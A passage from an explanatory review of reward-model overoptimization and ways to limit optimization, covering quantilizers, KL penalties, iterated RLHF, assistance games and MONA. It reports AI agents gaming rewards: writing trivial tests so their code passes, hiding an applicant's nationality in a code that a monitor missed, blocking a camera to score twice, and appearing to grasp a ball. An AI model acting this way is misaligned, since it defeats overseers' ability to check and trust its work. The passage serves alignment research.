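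They considered satisficers and quantilizers and did not expect either to be worthwhile, because such a limit "uniformly restricts the agent's planning and execution capabilities". It reduces performance as much on safe tasks as on dangerous ones. For example, a quantilizer that files documents has to stay close to ordinary ways of filing them, even though a brilliant new way might be harmless.

No measurements support this argument about lost performance, and Shah and colleagues say that more experiments are needed. The argument also applies less to Gillen's design than to a plain quantilizer. His formula steers a system away from policies whose value it cannot predict with confidence, so it sacrifices less performance where the predictions are good. A developer could also use a strict limit for some tasks and none for others.

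Shah and colleagues still see limits on optimization as a complement to better oversight, because a limit can prevent a failure that the judges would not have noticed. One kind of limit makes an agent act as though it were less certain about the world. They think this has serious drawbacks in its pure form but may be improvable. They most favour limiting how far ahead training looks, provided that an overseer rewards good planning.

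### What a better proxy achieved in experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) makes the most direct comparison between improving a proxy and limiting optimization. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true objective. They used it to label which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models on these labels to serve as proxies. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n*, which keeps the highest-scoring of *n* answers.

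The true score first rose and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and let *R* be the gain in true score. The results fitted two formulas:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how fast further optimization reverses the gains. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

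With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β = 5, where the gain is α²/4β = 2.5. Halving β doubles both, to a distance of 10 and a gain of 5. With the original β, stopping at half the best distance gives a gain of 1.875, which is 75% of the peak. In general, a developer who goes a fraction *f* of the way to the best distance keeps *f*(2 − *f*) of the peak gain, so stopping at 90% loses only 1%. Going too far loses as much gain as stopping short by the same distance. At twice the best distance the gain is zero, and beyond that the model is worse than it was at the start.

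These coefficients are only illustrative. Gao and colleagues tested best-of-*n* up to a KL divergence of about 10 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). A distance of 5 means 25 nats, which would require choosing from about 200 billion answers, while half that distance requires only about 1,400. On this curve, reaching the full gain therefore takes about 140 million times as much sampling as reaching three quarters of it, and a developer might well give up the last quarter just to save compute.

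Larger reward models produced better curves, and the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the model's size. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly the same and β fell, so a larger proxy mainly postponed the harm. The effect can be large, because the curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 20 and raises the gain there from 1.4 to 5.0, if the formula holds that far.

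More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. Surprisingly, a larger language model did not exploit the proxy sooner. The true scores of models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

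Gao and colleagues also tried limiting optimization by subtracting a penalty for KL divergence during reinforcement learning, as developers often do. The penalty made the true score level off earlier, but at any given distance from the original model, the true score was the same with or without it. The penalty therefore worked like stopping early, affecting how far the model moved, while the quality of the reward model determined the true score at each distance. This is the best experimental argument for working on the objective, though Gao and colleagues warned that the result might depend heavily on their training settings.

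*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns against using KL divergence to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling to achieve the same gain, so a limit that is strict for reinforcement learning may be far too loose for best-of-*n*.

### Where the result stands

Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. *RePO* (2025) reports a good fit for another such method, using a different measure of distance. Both papers used GPT-4's judgements as the true score.

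Aouad and colleagues' theory accounts for the early part of the curve. When data are plentiful, their upper bound on the gain grows in proportion to *d*, as Gao's curves nearly do at first. Their slow growth with data also persisted for reward models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and when random noise changed about a third of the training labels.

The finding about the KL penalty is less certain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL distance but requires more training steps. If that is right in general, a limit can improve the curve as well as determine the point reached on it.

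All of these studies used a model as the judge. They are good evidence that optimizing an imperfect copy of a judge first helps and then hurts. They provide much less evidence about where the peak lies when people are the judges, or when the system is capable enough to manipulate its proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues expected that their formulas might break down in that case and advised caution in extrapolating them.

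### Updating the objective during use

A proxy becomes less accurate as the model moves away from the answers people have judged. One obvious remedy is to collect new judgements on the model's new answers and retrain the proxy. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that if a model covers the same total distance *d* in *k* rounds, with a new reward model each time, the true score rises by an extra β*d* log *k*. A second round adds 0.69β*d*, a third adds 0.41β*d* and a fourth adds 0.29β*d*. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which means retraining does not correct any errors that lower α.

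Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with four rounds on a small language model, again with a larger reward model in place of people. After one round, the true score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came by the third round, and some over-optimization remained in every setup they tried.

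Two choices mattered most. Training each new reward model on all the judgements collected so far worked better than using only the latest, and restarting each round from the original language model was safest. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest version, the model over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered, even though its reward model kept improving with new judgements.

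*Assistance games* take the idea further by never giving the system a fixed objective. The person and the machine are both rewarded for achieving the person's true objective, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it from what the person does. Shah and colleagues note that such agents might provide some of the benefits of corrigibility, since an agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to accept correction.

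For example, suppose a robot is painting a car pink. A plain body-shop job is worth 3 to the owner. A lacquer job is worth 5 if she doesn't mind solvent in the drain and −20 if she does, and the delay from asking her subtracts 0.5. If the robot assigns a 30% chance that she minds, the expected value is −2.5 for going ahead with the lacquer and 3.9 for asking first, so it asks. If it assigns only a 1% chance, the expected value is 4.75 for going ahead and 4.48 for asking, so it pours the solvent down the drain without asking. If 30% of owners actually mind, the second robot's jobs are worth −2.5 on average.

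The error is now in the robot's estimate of how much it doesn't know, rather than in the proxy. A robot whose list of possible objections doesn't include drains will never ask about them. Gillen faces the same problem in deciding how far to trust learned scores, though his limit at least depends on a test of those scores.

All such methods, including the continual updating that Marklund and colleagues suggest, rely on overseers who can judge well, in time, and without the system's influence. Shah and colleagues expect to need AI judges because people cannot review everything. These judges must recognize cases they cannot handle and pass them on, but Shah and colleagues describe language models as "spotty" at reporting their own uncertainty. They also warn that training against a judge may teach a system to hide bad behaviour from it, so developers should check the result with a method not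 used in training.

### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) changes both the limit and the objective. The method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", targets multi-step cheating, where an early action makes a later reward undeserved.

One of their test worlds is a simple grid in which an agent should deliver one block while a camera watches. If it blocks the camera first, it can score twice. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each action for everything that follows from it, so blocking the camera looks good because it leads to two points instead of one. MONA gives each action only two kinds of credit:

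reward for an action = immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, and an overseer who sees no use for it gives it no approval, so the agent doesn't learn to do it. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognize the trick, as long as the action doesn't look helpful.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. They then tested the method in two tasks with agents based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model. In the first task, an agent wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. Across ten runs, it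 earned high rewards in training but did badly on better tests it had not seen. The MONA agent earned lower rewards but did much better on the unseen tests.

In the second task, an agent summarized a loan application and then decided on it. The applicant's nationality helped predict the outcome, but a monitor penalized any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the agent to hide the nationality in a code the monitor missed, but MONA did not. Farquhar and colleagues also found that rough approval could work well. However, the cheating could return if the approval depended on what happened after the action, because the agent would then get credit for the results of its tricks.

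MONA limits how far ahead training optimizes, but not how hard the agent optimizes each step. An agent can still learn to flatter a user, because a flattering answer is rewarded immediately, and the agent has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its actions. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately has almost the opposite weakness, since it limits rare single actions but not harmful combinations of actions. A developer could combine the two by sampling each action from the top fraction of ordinary actions, ranked by MONA's score, though Farquhar and colleagues did not test this.

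MONA also rules out some good strategies. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts at first took for a mistake and that no human overseer would have approved in advance. Farquhar and colleagues think losing such strategies is justified only when unfamiliar strategies could be very harmful. In January 2025 they judged that the risks from the systems of the time were too limited to justify the loss, and they recommended against using MONA on those systems yet. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 weaken the premise that the risks are so limited.

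### Errors that nobody has found

People can only correct an objective's errors if they notice them. More judgements and larger reward models bring the proxy closer to the judge, but Gao and colleagues point out that the judge may be wrong too. They give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to *look* as though it was grasping a ball. A million more judgements from the same viewpoint would have taught it to look more convincing. In their own experiment, they could see where the true score peaked only because they could measure it, which a developer who relies on fallible judges cannot do.

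A quantilizer's bound still covers errors of this sort because it depends on the record of ordinary behaviour rather than the judges' opinions. The case for a limit is therefore strongest in work that people have long done fairly safely but cannot score well, such as advising a family or running a school. It is weak where people can test the result directly. If a computer can check a mathematical proof, limiting the search for proofs makes the system less capable and prevents few errors in them, although the system could still do harm in other ways while it searches.

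Work that nobody has done before is the hardest case for both approaches. Judges cannot score it reliably, and no record of ordinary behaviour shows that it is safe. An argument like Wentworth's, which starts from a definition instead of a record, could in principle still apply, but nobody has such a definition of human values.

### When one kind of work replaces the other

Gao's best-of-*n* formula can also show how the two kinds of work interact. With α = 1, these are the gains for three proxies and three limits on distance:

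| Quality of the proxy | Stop at *d* = 2.5 | Stop at *d* = 5 | Stop at *d* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (β = 0.2) | 1.25 | 0 | −10 |
| Medium (β = 0.1) | 1.88 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Good (β = 0.05) | 2.19 | 3.75 | 5 |

A developer who has gone as far as *d* = 10 with the medium proxy has gained nothing. Improving the proxy would raise the gain to 5, and stopping at *d* = 5 would raise it to 2.5. Doing both gives only 3.75, because the limit that helped with the old proxy reduces the gain from the new one. Here the two kinds of work are substitutes, since each prevents the same harm.

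A better proxy also helps less under a stricter limit. Replacing the medium proxy with the good one adds 5 at *d* = 10 but only 0.31 at *d* = 2.5. Someone who means to keep a strict limit forever, as Heitzig would with a ban on maximizing, has less reason to work on a more accurate proxy than someone who plans to loosen the limit as the proxy improves.

The comparison changes if the developer doesn't know which proxy is in use. Stopping at *d* = 2.5 is the only choice in the table that gains something in every row. If tests showed that the proxy was good, the developer could go on to *d* = 10 and more than double the gain, from 2.19 to 5. If they showed that it was poor, the developer could avoid a disaster. Testing the proxy is therefore valuable because the developer can adjust the limit in response, and the limit can't safely be raised without the tests.

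Wolf and colleagues' results show another way a limit on optimization helps work on the objective. New judgements improved the model when each round began from a sound starting point, but did not repair one that had already been optimized too far. If a developer cannot simply restore an old copy because the system has since acted in the world, limiting each round keeps the next correction useful. It also keeps the system near the cases that people have judged, where their judgements are most informative.

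Stopping optimization early takes almost no research but gives up performance the system could have had. Improving the proxy takes data and researchers' time, with diminishing returns, as Aouad and colleagues found. Wentworth hopes to avoid this gradual work, but his programme may give developers little protection until it succeeds, so they need a limit on optimization in the meantime, however likely the programme is to succeed. Research on testing proxies is the easiest to justify under either approach, because the same tests reveal errors to correct and show how far developers can loosen the limit.
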